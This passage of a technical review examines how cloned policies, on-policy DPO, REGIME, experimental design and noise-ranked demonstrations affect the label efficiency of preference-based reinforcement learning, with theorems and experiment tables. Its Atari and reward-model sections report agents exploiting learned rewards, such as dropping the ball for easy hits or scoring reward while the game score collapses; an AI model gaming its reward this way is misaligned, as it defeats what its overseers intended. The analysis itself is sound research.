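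5. The algorithm re-estimates how much people care about each feature, discards policies that can no longer be the best, and returns to step 3. It does this *T* times.

The radius of the ball is a Hellinger distance, which measures how much the runs of two policies overlap. If *P*(τ) and *Q*(τ) are the probabilities that the policies produce trajectory τ, the distance is

$$D_H(P,Q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_\tau \sqrt{P(\tau)\,Q(\tau)}}$$

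The distance between two policies is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same run. If both policies are deterministic and act in the same world, the square of the distance is the probability that a run reaches a situation where they act differently. A distance of 0.2 then means that this happens in 4% of runs. The ball contains the demonstrator's policy with high probability. Its radius shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve it.

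Macuglia and colleagues measure success by regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy. Each round's loss is the average shortfall of the two policies that the robot runs. These losses are irrelevant if only the final policy matters. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) study this case, called best policy identification, in *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback*.

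The regret bound also depends on γ_min, the smallest non-zero probability with which the demonstrator meets a particular situation and takes a particular action at a particular step. If the demonstrator catches a slipping plate at step 12 in one run out of 100, γ_min is at most 0.01. A small γ_min weakens the bound because the demonstrations contain few examples of such rare moments. With high probability,

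$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\le\tilde{\mathcal O}\left(\sqrt T\,\sqrt{\log\left(1+\frac Tn\right)}+\frac{\sqrt T}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right)$$

where the symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. For 1,000 comparisons and a γ_min of 0.01, the two quantities that multiply √*T* are:

| Demonstrations | √log(1+*T*/*n*) | 1/√(*n*γ_min) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

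The full theorem, in the paper's appendix, is less favourable. Its logarithm contains a term that scales as *T*/√(*n*γ_min) as well as the one that scales as *T*/*n*. With constants left out and γ_min set to its best possible value of 1, the factor in the middle column falls only from about 2.4 with 10 demonstrations to 1.2 with 100,000. Another term shrinks as *n*^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many demonstrations. The bound still approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate, but far more slowly than in the short version.

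### How much the preferences contribute

The theorem assumes that the demonstrator follows the best available policy. With enough demonstrations, the clone therefore approaches that policy through cloning alone, and preferences can improve it only a little.

The formulas support a stronger conclusion than the paper draws. When *n* is much larger than *T*, a regret bound of the same order as the paper's would hold even if the annotator answered at random. Macuglia and colleagues show that the average features of any two policies in the ball differ by at most 4√2*B*/√*n*, where *B* limits the size of the features. This bound makes regret fall as *n* grows. It also means that every policy in the ball is within a constant times 1/√*n* of the best one, so *T* rounds of arbitrary choices add at most a constant times *T*/√*n* of regret. The first term of the paper's regret bound is also about *T*/√*n*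 when *n* is much larger than *T*.

A second inference from the same formulas is that regret can fall while each comparison provides less information about what people want. The information in a comparison grows with the square of the feature difference, so it shrinks as 1/*n*. Suppose *B* is 1 and annotators compare 1,000 pairs, each of which differs in a single feature by as much as the ball allows. The standard error on that feature's weight is then at least 0.035 with 10 demonstrations, 0.35 with 1,000 and 3.5 with 100,000. If the true weight is about 1, the last estimate is nearly worthless.

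This loss of information is greatest in predictable tasks. The limit applies to the policies' average features, but annotators see single runs, which also differ by chance. If plates slip at random, two nearly identical policies can still produce an informative pair of runs.

A poor reward estimate does no harm while the robot stays inside the ball, where every policy is about equally good. It becomes a problem if developers later use the estimate to judge new behaviour, such as stacking plates. If stacking is better than anything the demonstrators did, the theorem's main assumption fails. A small ball around single-plate behaviour may then exclude the better policy, and collecting more labels cannot correct this.

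### Experiments with BRIDGE

Macuglia and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated annotators on four tasks:

| Task | What the agent does | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| StarMDP | Moves between five states for 8 steps, with 30% of moves going astray | 2 |
| Gridworld | Crosses a 4×4 grid with obstacles and penalties in 10 steps | 10 |
| Reacher | Moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target in 50 steps | 20 |
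| Ant | Walks on four legs for 100 steps | 30 |

BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret on all four tasks than both the clone alone and an online preference learner that had no ball to restrict its search. The experiments on the continuous tasks, Reacher and Ant, used 20 random seeds. For the two discrete tasks, the paper gives the number of seeds as 20 in one place and 30 in another.

The experiments differ from the theory in several ways. They measure the shortfall of the policy that the algorithm currently rates best, whereas the theorem covers the two policies it runs. In Reacher and Ant, the candidates were copies of the clone with random noise added to their network weights. The online learner searched all of them, while BRIDGE searched only those whose average features were close to the clone's. Each round compared the policy currently rated best with a random candidate and collected ten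 labels on that pair. The results are good evidence that discarding candidates whose features are far from the clone's speeds up the search, but they do not show that a clone produces more informative pairs than another sampler would.

The theoretical radius is also too large to use. A Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, but for Gridworld with 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a radius of at least 34. A ball that size contains every policy. The researchers' filter did remove policies in Gridworld, so it must have used a much smaller radius. This table shows the percentage of candidates that survived, averaged over 100 runs, when the researchers replaced some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones:

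| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

With perfect demonstrations, 1,000 recordings ruled out 92% of the candidates, but they ruled out less than 5% when one action in five was replaced. Human demonstrators also make mistakes, so their recordings may narrow the search much less than those of the theorem's ideal expert.

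On Reacher, a large radius made BRIDGE perform almost like the unrestricted learner, while a very small one excluded the good policies and left regret that labels could not remove. The choice of features also mattered a great deal. Reacher penalises harsh movements through the square of the force applied, which an average of positions and actions cannot represent, so with those generic features the algorithm could not distinguish policies that differed only in harshness. It learned much faster with features modelled on the true reward, but developers who already know the form of the reward have less need of preferences.

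### Sampling again from the updated policy

BRIDGE's guarantee is strongest when the clone is already close to the best policy. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed language models that may start much further away. Their target is the policy that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty for diverging from the SFT model. They represent each policy by its weights on known features and define the distance ρ between two policies as the distance between their weights.

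Their coverage number *C* compares how much the features vary among the target's answers and among the sampler's. If *C* is 100, some combination of features has up to 100 times as much variance under the target. Suppose annotators label *m* pairs that all come from the initial policy. For any learning method, there is then a target for which the expected error is at least of order

$$\min\left(\frac{C}{m},\;\frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

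where the error is the KL divergence between the target and the learned policy, and *d* is the number of features. The 1/*d*² matters only for small datasets. After that, the error can shrink no faster than *C*/*m*, whether developers use DPO or something cleverer. If another model wrote the answers, its coverage number takes the place of *C*.

The hard case in the proof resembles a near-deterministic clone. The initial policy gives almost all its probability to one answer and splits the rest equally among the others, while a good policy would use all the answers about equally often. Most pairs then contain the same answer twice, so their labels provide no information.

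On-policy DPO avoids this limit by generating new pairs after each update. In each round, the current policy generates two answers to each prompt, an annotator picks one, and DPO trains on the new batch with the original SFT model as the reference. Kim and colleagues proved that if each batch is large enough relative to *C*, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor that depends on the batch size but not on *C*.

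They call the mechanism coverage improvement. The first batch is poor, but it moves the policy somewhat closer to the target. The new policy's answers vary more as the target's do, so its coverage number is lower and the next batch is more informative. In symbols, the distance after a round obeys roughly

$$\rho_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A\,C(\rho_k)}{m}$$

where *m* is now the size of one batch, *A* is a constant and *C*(ρ) is the worst coverage number at distance ρ from the target. In general, *C*(ρ) is at most e^(2ρ). Suppose it equals that limit, the policy starts at a distance of 3, and the first batch halves the distance. Further batches of the same size then take it from 1.5 to 0.33, 0.10 and 0.08. If all four batches came from the initial policy, the distance would be 0.75.

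A fixed sampler needs on the order of *C*/ε² labels to reduce the distance from ρ₀ to ε. On-policy DPO needs the larger of ρ₀²/ε² and *C* log(ρ₀/ε), up to logarithmic factors. With *C* = 10,000, ρ₀ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the fixed sampler needs a million labels and on-policy DPO needs about four rounds of 10,000. These figures leave out constants that may be large, and the upper bound also grows with the number of features. On-policy sampling still needs about *C* labels in its first batch. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more of the labels in the early rounds, when coverage is poor, and in the last round, when precision matters.

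The theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the chosen features can describe the target. It also requires an annotator to be available in every round, which is easier to arrange with a program than with people.

These results are compatible with those for BRIDGE. If demonstrations have already brought the clone close to the target, *C* is close to 1 and resampling offers little advantage. The lower bound also assumes a fixed sampler, so it does not apply to BRIDGE, which keeps changing the policies it compares, but it does apply to the simpler practice of labelling one large set of the clone's outputs. That practice is most wasteful when developers expect the final policy to behave very differently from the clone.

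### Two rounds with a designed sampler

Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler that removes the dependence on *C* and needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the other half from a fixed distribution of prompts and answers that developers can compute before training.

The researchers choose this distribution by G-optimal design, a method from classical statistics that minimises the largest uncertainty about any possible answer. For the robot, the design would include stacked and dropped plates in suitable proportions even if the clone never produced them. Because labels depend only on differences between answers, they measure each answer's features relative to an average for its prompt. They first find the best mix of answers for each prompt and then decide how often to use each prompt.

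In the first round, the designed half ensures that no direction in the feature space is badly estimated, so the updated policy has good coverage. The second round refines the estimate where the target's answers vary. The number of labels needed is of order *d*ρ₀²/ε², with no factor of *C*.

The design is hard to compute because it requires a separate calculation for every prompt, over all the answers that someone might want to compare. A language model can write far too many answers to list, so developers would have to work from a shortlist, and the guarantee would cover only the answers on it. The main experiments test fresh sampling without the designed half.

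### Experiments with fresh samples

In the first experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. In each of five rounds, the current policy wrote two summaries of every post and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one. As a baseline, the researchers ran DPO for five passes over the pairs from the first round. They repeated both procedures five times and had GPT-5-mini compare the resulting summaries with the SFT model's.

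On-policy DPO improved substantially over the rounds, while DPO on the fixed pairs levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. But the on-policy version also received five times as many labelled pairs, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of better samples from the benefit of more labels. A fairer control would draw five different batches from the SFT model.

A second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and measured how often its answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length. The win rate was 32.0% before training and 41.3% after three passes over fixed pairs. With fresh pairs, it was 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. The advantage of fresh pairs appeared only after the policy began generating new data, as the theory predicts, although new labels alone could also produce that pattern.

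When the annotator is itself a reward model, developers can train on the probability it assigns to each answer being better, rather than on a win or loss. In theory this removes the noise of individual labels, so the distance to the target shrinks as 1/*m* instead of 1/√*m* until the reward model's own errors dominate. In the chat experiment, a method of this kind reached 44.0% with fresh answers and 36.5% with fixed ones.

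### REGIME: exploring before anyone labels

On-policy sampling makes annotators wait for each policy update. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) remove this wait in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by finishing all exploration before collecting any preferences. Their algorithm, REGIME, needs no demonstrations.

The robot first explores until it can predict the results of its actions accurately under any policy that the developers might consider. Using this model of the world, the algorithm assembles a list of policy pairs. At each step it adds the pair whose average features differ most in directions that the list covers poorly:

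$$(\pi^0,\pi^1)=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}\;\big\|\hat\phi(\pi)-\hat\phi(\pi')\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

Here φ̂(π) is the predicted average of the features under policy π, and Σ accumulates the feature differences of pairs already on the list. The robot then runs every pair once, and annotators can label all of them in parallel. Finally, the developers fit the reward and compute the best policy for it.

The exploration does not depend on the labels, so the same trajectories can be used to learn several different rewards. To come within ε of the best policy's return, REGIME needs on the order of κ²*d*²/ε² labels, where κ is again the inverse of the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. This number does not depend on how many situations and actions the task has.

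An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues needs as many labels as trajectories, on the order of (|S|²|A|*d* + κ²*d*²)/ε², where |S|, |A| and *d* are the numbers of situations, actions and features. In a task with 1,000 situations, 10 actions, 10 features and returns between 0 and 1, that is about 100 million/ε² labels. REGIME needs only about 2,600/ε² labels but still has to collect the 100 million/ε² trajectories. It saves the annotators' time but not the robot's, so it suits tasks with a fast simulator.

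The label count is still sensitive to the scale of the reward. If returns range up to 5 instead of 1, κ² grows almost 900-fold. The full bound also grows with the fifth power of the task's length. Zhan and colleagues reduce the sensitivity to reward scale in a variant where annotators compare two actions in the same situation and assume that the best policy takes over afterwards. Most single mistakes are recoverable, so the gaps in reward are smaller and κ is lower. Annotators may find these comparisons harder because they have to imagine the rest of the run.

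### Choosing batches by experimental design

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the maximisation in REGIME is computationally intractable even in tasks with finitely many situations, and they replace it with random choices. Their algorithm randomly draws a set of reward weights near the current estimate, with more variation where the estimate is uncertain. It trains a policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, then pairs a run from that policy with a run from a comparison policy. If the labels so far leave the damage weight unclear, some draws will penalise damage heavily and others hardly at all, so the resulting policies will differ in how much they avoid damage.

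The practical version of the algorithm collects a large batch of pairs before obtaining labels. It then uses D-optimal design to select pairs from the batch that increase the determinant of the information matrix *V*, which is the sum of ΔφΔφᵀ over the labelled pairs. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights.

The 400 pairs from the table-clearing clone in the earlier example give *V* an entry of 400 for progress and 4 for damage, so the determinant is 1,600. Adding a pair that differs by one unit of progress raises it to 401 × 4 = 1,604, while adding one that differs by one unit of damage raises it to 400 × 5 = 2,000, so the algorithm would choose the damage pair. It may submit the same pair several times if that is more useful than labelling a new one. It stops once the selected labels are as informative as one label on every pair in the batch would be.

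The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If there are 10 features, a new batch starts each time the determinant doubles, and the remaining constants are set to 1, there are at most about 67 batches in 1,000 rounds and 166 in a million. Annotators can work in parallel within a batch.

The regret is of order √(κ*d*³*T*), ignoring logarithmic factors. The experimental design does not improve this guarantee, and an earlier result shows that in the worst case any algorithm with regret of order √*T* needs on the order of *T* labels. Design can still reduce the number of labels needed in easier cases. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithm on Cartpole, a simulated task of keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, with preferences generated from the true reward. Over ten runs, it performed about as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward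 and needed far fewer labels than the versions without design. Cartpole is a very simple task, and the test involved no human annotators. Each round requires a full run of reinforcement learning, which would take a lot of compute for a large model.

### What each guarantee requires

The four approaches place their burdens differently:

| Method | Main assumptions | Labels | Rounds of labelling | Risk of exploration |
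|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | Optimal demonstrator; known features | *T*, with regret that falls as demonstrations increase | *T* | Low if policies near the clone are safe |
| On-policy DPO | Target fits known features; annotator available every round | Larger of ρ₀²/ε² and *C* log(ρ₀/ε) | About log(ρ₀/ε) | Low when outputs are only text for review |
| REGIME | Known features; accurate model of the world; very hard optimisation | κ²*d*²/ε² | 1 | High outside a simulator |
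| Random exploration with D-optimal design | Known features; reinforcement learning that works for any reward | Up to order *T*, fewer in easy cases | About *d* log *T* | High outside a simulator |

The label counts are not directly comparable. For REGIME, ε is a shortfall in reward, but for on-policy DPO it is a distance between policies' weights. The guarantees for BRIDGE and the random-exploration method instead bound losses during learning. All four methods use the Bradley–Terry model, and their guarantees depend on features that developers would first have to find or learn in practice.

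Informative comparisons often require behaviour that a careful developer would avoid. To learn how much people mind broken plates, REGIME may deliberately compare a careful policy with a destructive one. Random exploration can try a reward under which breaking plates is good. Both are acceptable in a simulator, but a hospital robot would need tighter limits. Developers could generate runs only from policies near the clone and use D-optimal design to choose which to label. This would make better use of the annotators' time, but if the policies must stay very close to the clone, few pairs will be informative.

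## Experiments in games and control tasks with simulated annotators

Experimenters rarely vary the sampling policy while holding everything else fixed, as theorists can. Ibarz and colleagues set this pattern in 2018 when they tested their clone-then-label procedure on Atari games. Demonstrations greatly reduced the labelling needed in some games, but it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the clone's trajectories. Later researchers took trajectories from other sources, including old recordings and simulated runs.

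### Cloned players in nine Atari games

An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. From these recordings, the researchers trained a network to score the expert's action above every alternative by a fixed margin, a form of behaviour cloning that uses scores instead of probabilities. A program then drew random pairs of 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, from the clone's play. A simulated annotator preferred the clip that earned more points, or called a tie.

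After collecting 500 labels, the researchers fitted a reward model, trained the policy on the demonstrations a second time, and began reinforcement learning. Over the next 50 million steps, they collected another 6,300 labels on clips from the changing policy, at a gradually decreasing rate. The clone therefore supplied about 7% of the labelled pairs.

The researchers compared four set-ups: imitation alone, preferences alone, demonstrations with preferences, and demonstrations with preferences and some automatic labels. They also tried schedules with 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, which cut the first batch to 250, 125 and 83. The table shows the average scores with 6,800 labels, and its last column includes the automatic labels.

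| Game | Demonstrator | Preferences alone | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from more labels | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
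| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none. The simulated annotator labels these pairs as ties, so the reward model learns little. An agent that starts without demonstrations may never reach the events that would make a comparison informative.

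In Enduro, a driving game, demonstrations lowered the agent's score. The demonstrator was weak, and the agent outperformed them with or without demonstrations. The score rose when the researchers gradually removed the pressure to imitate the demonstrator during training.

### How much human time the demonstrations saved

Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. This time includes both labelling, at 750 pairs an hour, and demonstrating, at the speed of the game.

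The largest reported saving is in Q\*bert, where an agent trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outscored one trained with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. At the reported rates, the demonstrations took about 1.4 hours and the 1,100 labels 1.5 hours, or 2.9 hours in total, against 9.1 hours for 6,800 labels. But the agent without demonstrations scored higher with 3,400 labels (7,800 points) than with 6,800 (5,800 points). Each score is an average of only three runs, and a shortage of labels clearly wasn't what held that agent back. The sixfold difference in labels is therefore a poor guide to the saving in other tasks.

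A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, significantly improved performance in the games where demonstrations helped, and half of the demonstrations worked about as well as the full set.

### Automatic labels

A program produced the automatic labels without an annotator. It paired each clip of the clone's play in the first batch with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration clip as better. The first batch's 500 pairs contain 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels.

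These labels raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They were essential in Private Eye, because ordinary preference labels made the agent much worse than imitation alone. They lowered the score in Breakout, where the best strategy is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball along the top. The demonstrator never did this, so labels that always favour the demonstrator can penalise better play. D-REX (2019) avoids direct comparisons with the demonstrator by ranking versions of a clone with different amounts of noise.

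The researchers also asked the annotator to compare two demonstration clips, to cover more of the game, but this made no difference. The gain from automatic labels may therefore depend on the contrast between the expert and the clone, although the two tests differ in other ways.

### People in place of the simulated annotator

In another set of runs, contractors with no reinforcement learning experience replaced the program. They labelled new clips about every six hours, on both the full and the 3,400-label schedules, and were told to judge only what happened in the clip.

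Human annotators' labels worked better than the simulated annotator's in Beamrider, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as well in most other games. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. The larger problem was that people rewarded what looked like good play. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

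The halving of human time was thus shown mainly with simulated annotators. All the human-labelled runs used demonstrations, so the experiment does not directly estimate how many human labels the demonstrations saved.

### Training on a frozen reward model

To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues froze the one from the most successful run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the beginning, it did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the reward from the model kept rising while the game score collapsed. The agent had found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly.

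In ordinary training, behaviour that exploits the reward model soon appears in the clips that the annotator sees, and new labels correct the model. Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation persisted only when they froze the reward model.

This does not directly test a dataset made only from a clone's trajectories, because the frozen models had learned from clips from every stage of training. A model fitted only to the clone's clips would have learned from less varied play and might be easier to exploit, but the study did not include one.

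McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, examined how the mix of labelled clips affects a frozen reward model. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with labels generated from the true reward. In some runs they trained the policy for longer between batches of labels while keeping the number of labels the same, so most of the clips showed good running. The policy did better, but new policies trained from scratch on the frozen reward model did worse, probably because the model was trained on few clips of the transition from bad running to good and therefore guided new policies poorly.

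A skilled clone would produce a similarly narrow set of clips. Labels on those clips might be adequate for training a policy that starts from the clone but poor for one that starts from random weights. McKinney and colleagues did not see the same effect in small tasks with a finite number of states, so the effect may depend on the task or the type of reward model.

### Separating the sampler from the starting policy

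In the Atari experiments, the clone generated the first trajectories and was the starting point for reinforcement learning. The demonstrations stayed permanently in the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the agent learns, and the agent sampled them more often than its own play. A penalty for departing from the expert's actions applied throughout training.

The runs with and without demonstrations differed in all of these ways at once, so the sampler alone may not explain the saving. The later queries also differed, because a policy that starts from a clone and keeps imitating the expert produces different clips for the rest of training. When the researchers phased out the imitation penalty, scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so at least part of the benefit in those games came from continued imitation. Like the tests of BRIDGE by Macuglia and colleagues,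 the comparison does not show whether the clone's pairs were more informative than another sampler's.

A cleaner experiment would cross two starting policies with two samplers. Training would begin either from the clone or from an untrained network, and the annotator would see clips either from the clone or from a policy that explores without demonstrations. All four combinations would use the same number of labels, collected in one batch, with no demonstrations in the replay buffer and no imitation penalty. Comparing the results of the two samplers for the same starting policy would show the effect of the clone's trajectories. The experimenters should also measure each reward model's accuracy on a common set of pairs that includes the final policies' behaviour.

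Another useful experiment would add a sampler that is as skilled as the clone but learned without demonstrations, to test whether annotators need expert-like trajectories or just competent ones.

### Queries from recorded trajectories

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, collected no new trajectories. They drew clips from an existing pool of recordings, asked a simulated oracle to compare the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, and trained a policy on the same pool without further interacting with the environment.

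In a simple maze, the pool contained trajectories of a ball travelling to random places. Labels for 15 pairs, five random and ten selected, gave a policy nearly as good as one trained with the true reward. In a larger maze, 15 labels were not enough. For HalfCheetah, where the pool came from a random policy, the 2021 paper reported that a policy trained with 150 labels matched one trained with the true reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) corrected this in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, reporting that 150 labels brought a noticeable improvement but did not match the true reward's performance.

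In both papers, the researchers replaced the true reward with a constant and found that policies trained on expert recordings did about as well as before. On expert HalfCheetah data, the score was 468 with the true reward and 511 with a constant. Many methods for learning from recordings mostly copy the data, so if the data are good, the reward hardly matters. In the larger maze, where the recordings were varied, the constant reward cut the score from 135 to 31. An experiment on a clone's trajectories could likewise produce a good final policy even if the preference labels contributed nothing.

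Varied recordings also allowed the agent to learn tasks that nobody had demonstrated. One of the researchers labelled clips of a ball moving between random points in a maze, and the agent learned to circle the maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a full circuit. An agent trained on 1,000 random runs of a cart with a swinging pole learned to balance the pole for 111 of 200 steps on average, up from 23 in the recordings. Random motion reaches most situations in tasks this simple, but not in Montezuma's Revenge. In the simple tasks, a clone that imitates one way of behaving could be a worse sampler than a random policy.

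In a pilot study, six people taught the agent a goal in the larger maze. The best version scored 123, compared to 135 with the true reward. All six people succeeded in teaching the circling behaviour.

### When the learner behaves unlike the recordings

Shin and colleagues trained the final policy on the pool, so it mostly stayed near behaviour the annotator had judged, but a policy that explores on its own may move away from that behaviour. Zhang, Bao and Kashima (2024), in *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences*, studied this mismatch in seven simulated control tasks. The recordings came from partly trained policies that had reached 20% of their final performance, or from a mixture of policies at 20% and 50%. A program labelled every pair among 50 clips (1,225 labels) or 25 clips (300 labels).

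In Pusher, a robot arm has to push a cylinder to a target. The recordings show the arm near the cylinder, but a new policy starts by moving the arm elsewhere. The reward model could not rank these early attempts correctly. The policy trained on 1,225 labels scored −4.2 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a fully trained one scores 1.

The remedy resembles Ibarz's automatic labels. As the policy learns, a program adds comparisons that rank a recorded step above one of the policy's own, so the reward model also covers the policy's behaviour. The recordings are mediocre and the policy should eventually surpass them, so the method also estimates how far to trust each added label. With 1,225 real labels, it raised the Pusher score to 0.71 and beat the fixed reward model in six of seven tasks. The advantage was less consistent with 300 labels. In a small test with human labels, a rival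 method based mainly on imitation did better on three of four datasets.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a related problem in training that collects labels while the policy learns. Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree often selects clips unlike the current policy's behaviour, so the labels do little to improve the policy. Choosing pairs by disagreement worked well for Shin and colleagues, probably because their final policy also learned from the pool. The paper proposes concentrating labels on the current policy's behaviour instead. This favours a clone's clips at the start of training but disfavours them later.

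### Changing only the starting policy

Two studies come close to the other half of the crossed experiment by comparing starting policies while keeping the labelled clips the same. Zhang and colleagues adapted the Atari method by starting from a clone of the recordings and keeping an imitation penalty. With 1,225 labels, these changes raised the score in Ant, a four-legged walking task, from −0.35 to 0.57 and helped in two other tasks. In Pusher, the adapted method failed as badly as the original. With 300 labels, the changes did not help even in Ant.

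Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar comparison on eight simulated robot tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. All methods used labels on random clips from a fixed pool and trained on the same recordings. With 100 labels, the average success rate was about 45% without cloning and 42% when the policy first cloned one expert demonstration. The average rose to about 62% when they instead used the demonstration to interpret the labels, giving more weight to steps in the labelled clips that resembled the expert's.

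A cloned starting policy was therefore not enough to produce large, reliable savings in these tasks. These results do not show that the Atari savings came from the clone's clips instead, because the clones in both studies were weak. One learned from mediocre recordings and the other from a single demonstration. Gao and colleagues also trained the policy entirely on a fixed pool, so a good start could not help it explore.

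### Simulated runs

In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) learned a simulation of the environment from recordings and collected preferences between runs inside it. Their method, Sim-OPRL, fits several reward models to the labels so far and trains a policy for each. It then runs these policies in the simulation and collects a preference for a pair of runs on which the reward models' predictions differ. The policies avoid situations that the recordings cover too poorly for the simulation to be reliable.

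This table gives the average number of simulated labels each approach needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale:

| Task | Pairs selected from recordings | Simulated runs | Runs in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze with four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

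Simulated runs needed fewer labels than recorded ones in every task because they focus on policies that could still be the best. A label on a recorded pair may improve the reward model in ways that are irrelevant to any good policy. Real runs did even better in most tasks because they also give the agent more information about how the environment works.

In the Star MDP, Pace and colleagues also varied the skill of the policy that produced the recordings. Labels were most effective when that policy was close to optimal, but a perfectly optimal policy made the reward hard to learn because its runs were too alike. Among these studies, this result gives the clearest experimental support for the theoretical point about near-deterministic clones. A sampler should be good enough to reach the relevant situations and varied enough to give the annotator a choice. However, the result comes from one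 very small task, and it does not isolate the recordings' value as queries because the experiment also used them to build the simulation.

### A few demonstrations and many wrong labels

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) follows the Atari pattern with much worse labels. It builds on PEBBLE, an algorithm that begins by rewarding a robot for visiting varied situations, so that the first clips are not all aimless. TREND replaces this exploration with a policy cloned from one to three demonstrations, and the policy continues to imitate them during reinforcement learning.

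The tasks were pressing a button, opening a drawer and using a hammer in Meta-World. A program used the true reward to label the clips and then flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. The paper does not state the total number of labels. For two evenly matched clips, a flip rate of ε multiplies the information in a label by (1−2ε)², so at 40%, 25 labels provide as much information as one correct label.

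TREND filters the labels with three reward models. Each model picks the 60% of pairs that best fit its current predictions and passes them to the next model for training. With 40% of the labels flipped, filtering raised the share of correct labels in the hammer task from 60% to about 80%.

On the button task at the same flip rate, PEBBLE failed completely. The filter alone raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. A demonstration without the filter prevented total failure but did not produce good performance. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to more informative pairs from the cloned policy, but they do not test this separately. As in Atari, the demonstration also provides a better starting policy and a steady supply of correct actions.

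In a further test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024, replaced the program as annotator. It mislabelled 36% of pairs in the drawer task, where TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time. In the other two tasks its error rate reached 50%, no better than guessing, and TREND performed poorly. Huang and colleagues note that annotators give less meaningful labels when two behaviours look alike. Random label flips do not reproduce this effect, because they affect easy and hard pairs equally. A consistent clone would produce many clips that look alike, so real annotators could mislabel more of its pairs than those from a more varied sampler.

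## Rankings made by adding noise to a cloned policy

Adding random actions to a consistent clone makes its clips easier to tell apart. It also lets a program label them, on the assumption that runs with more random actions are worse. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) used such labels, without any human comparisons, to train agents that outperformed their demonstrators.

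### From a few demonstrations to thousands of labels

Their method is called Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX). For the table-clearing robot, it would work like this:

1. The developers clone a few demonstrations, which can be mediocre.
2. They choose a series of noise levels. At level ε, the robot takes a random action with probability ε at each step and follows the clone otherwise.
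3. The robot clears the table several times at each level. With no noise it might drop a fork, at 25% it breaks plates, and at 100% it just waves its arm about.
4. A program pairs runs from different levels and marks the one with less noise as better.
5. The developers fit a reward model to these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss and train a new policy on it by reinforcement learning.

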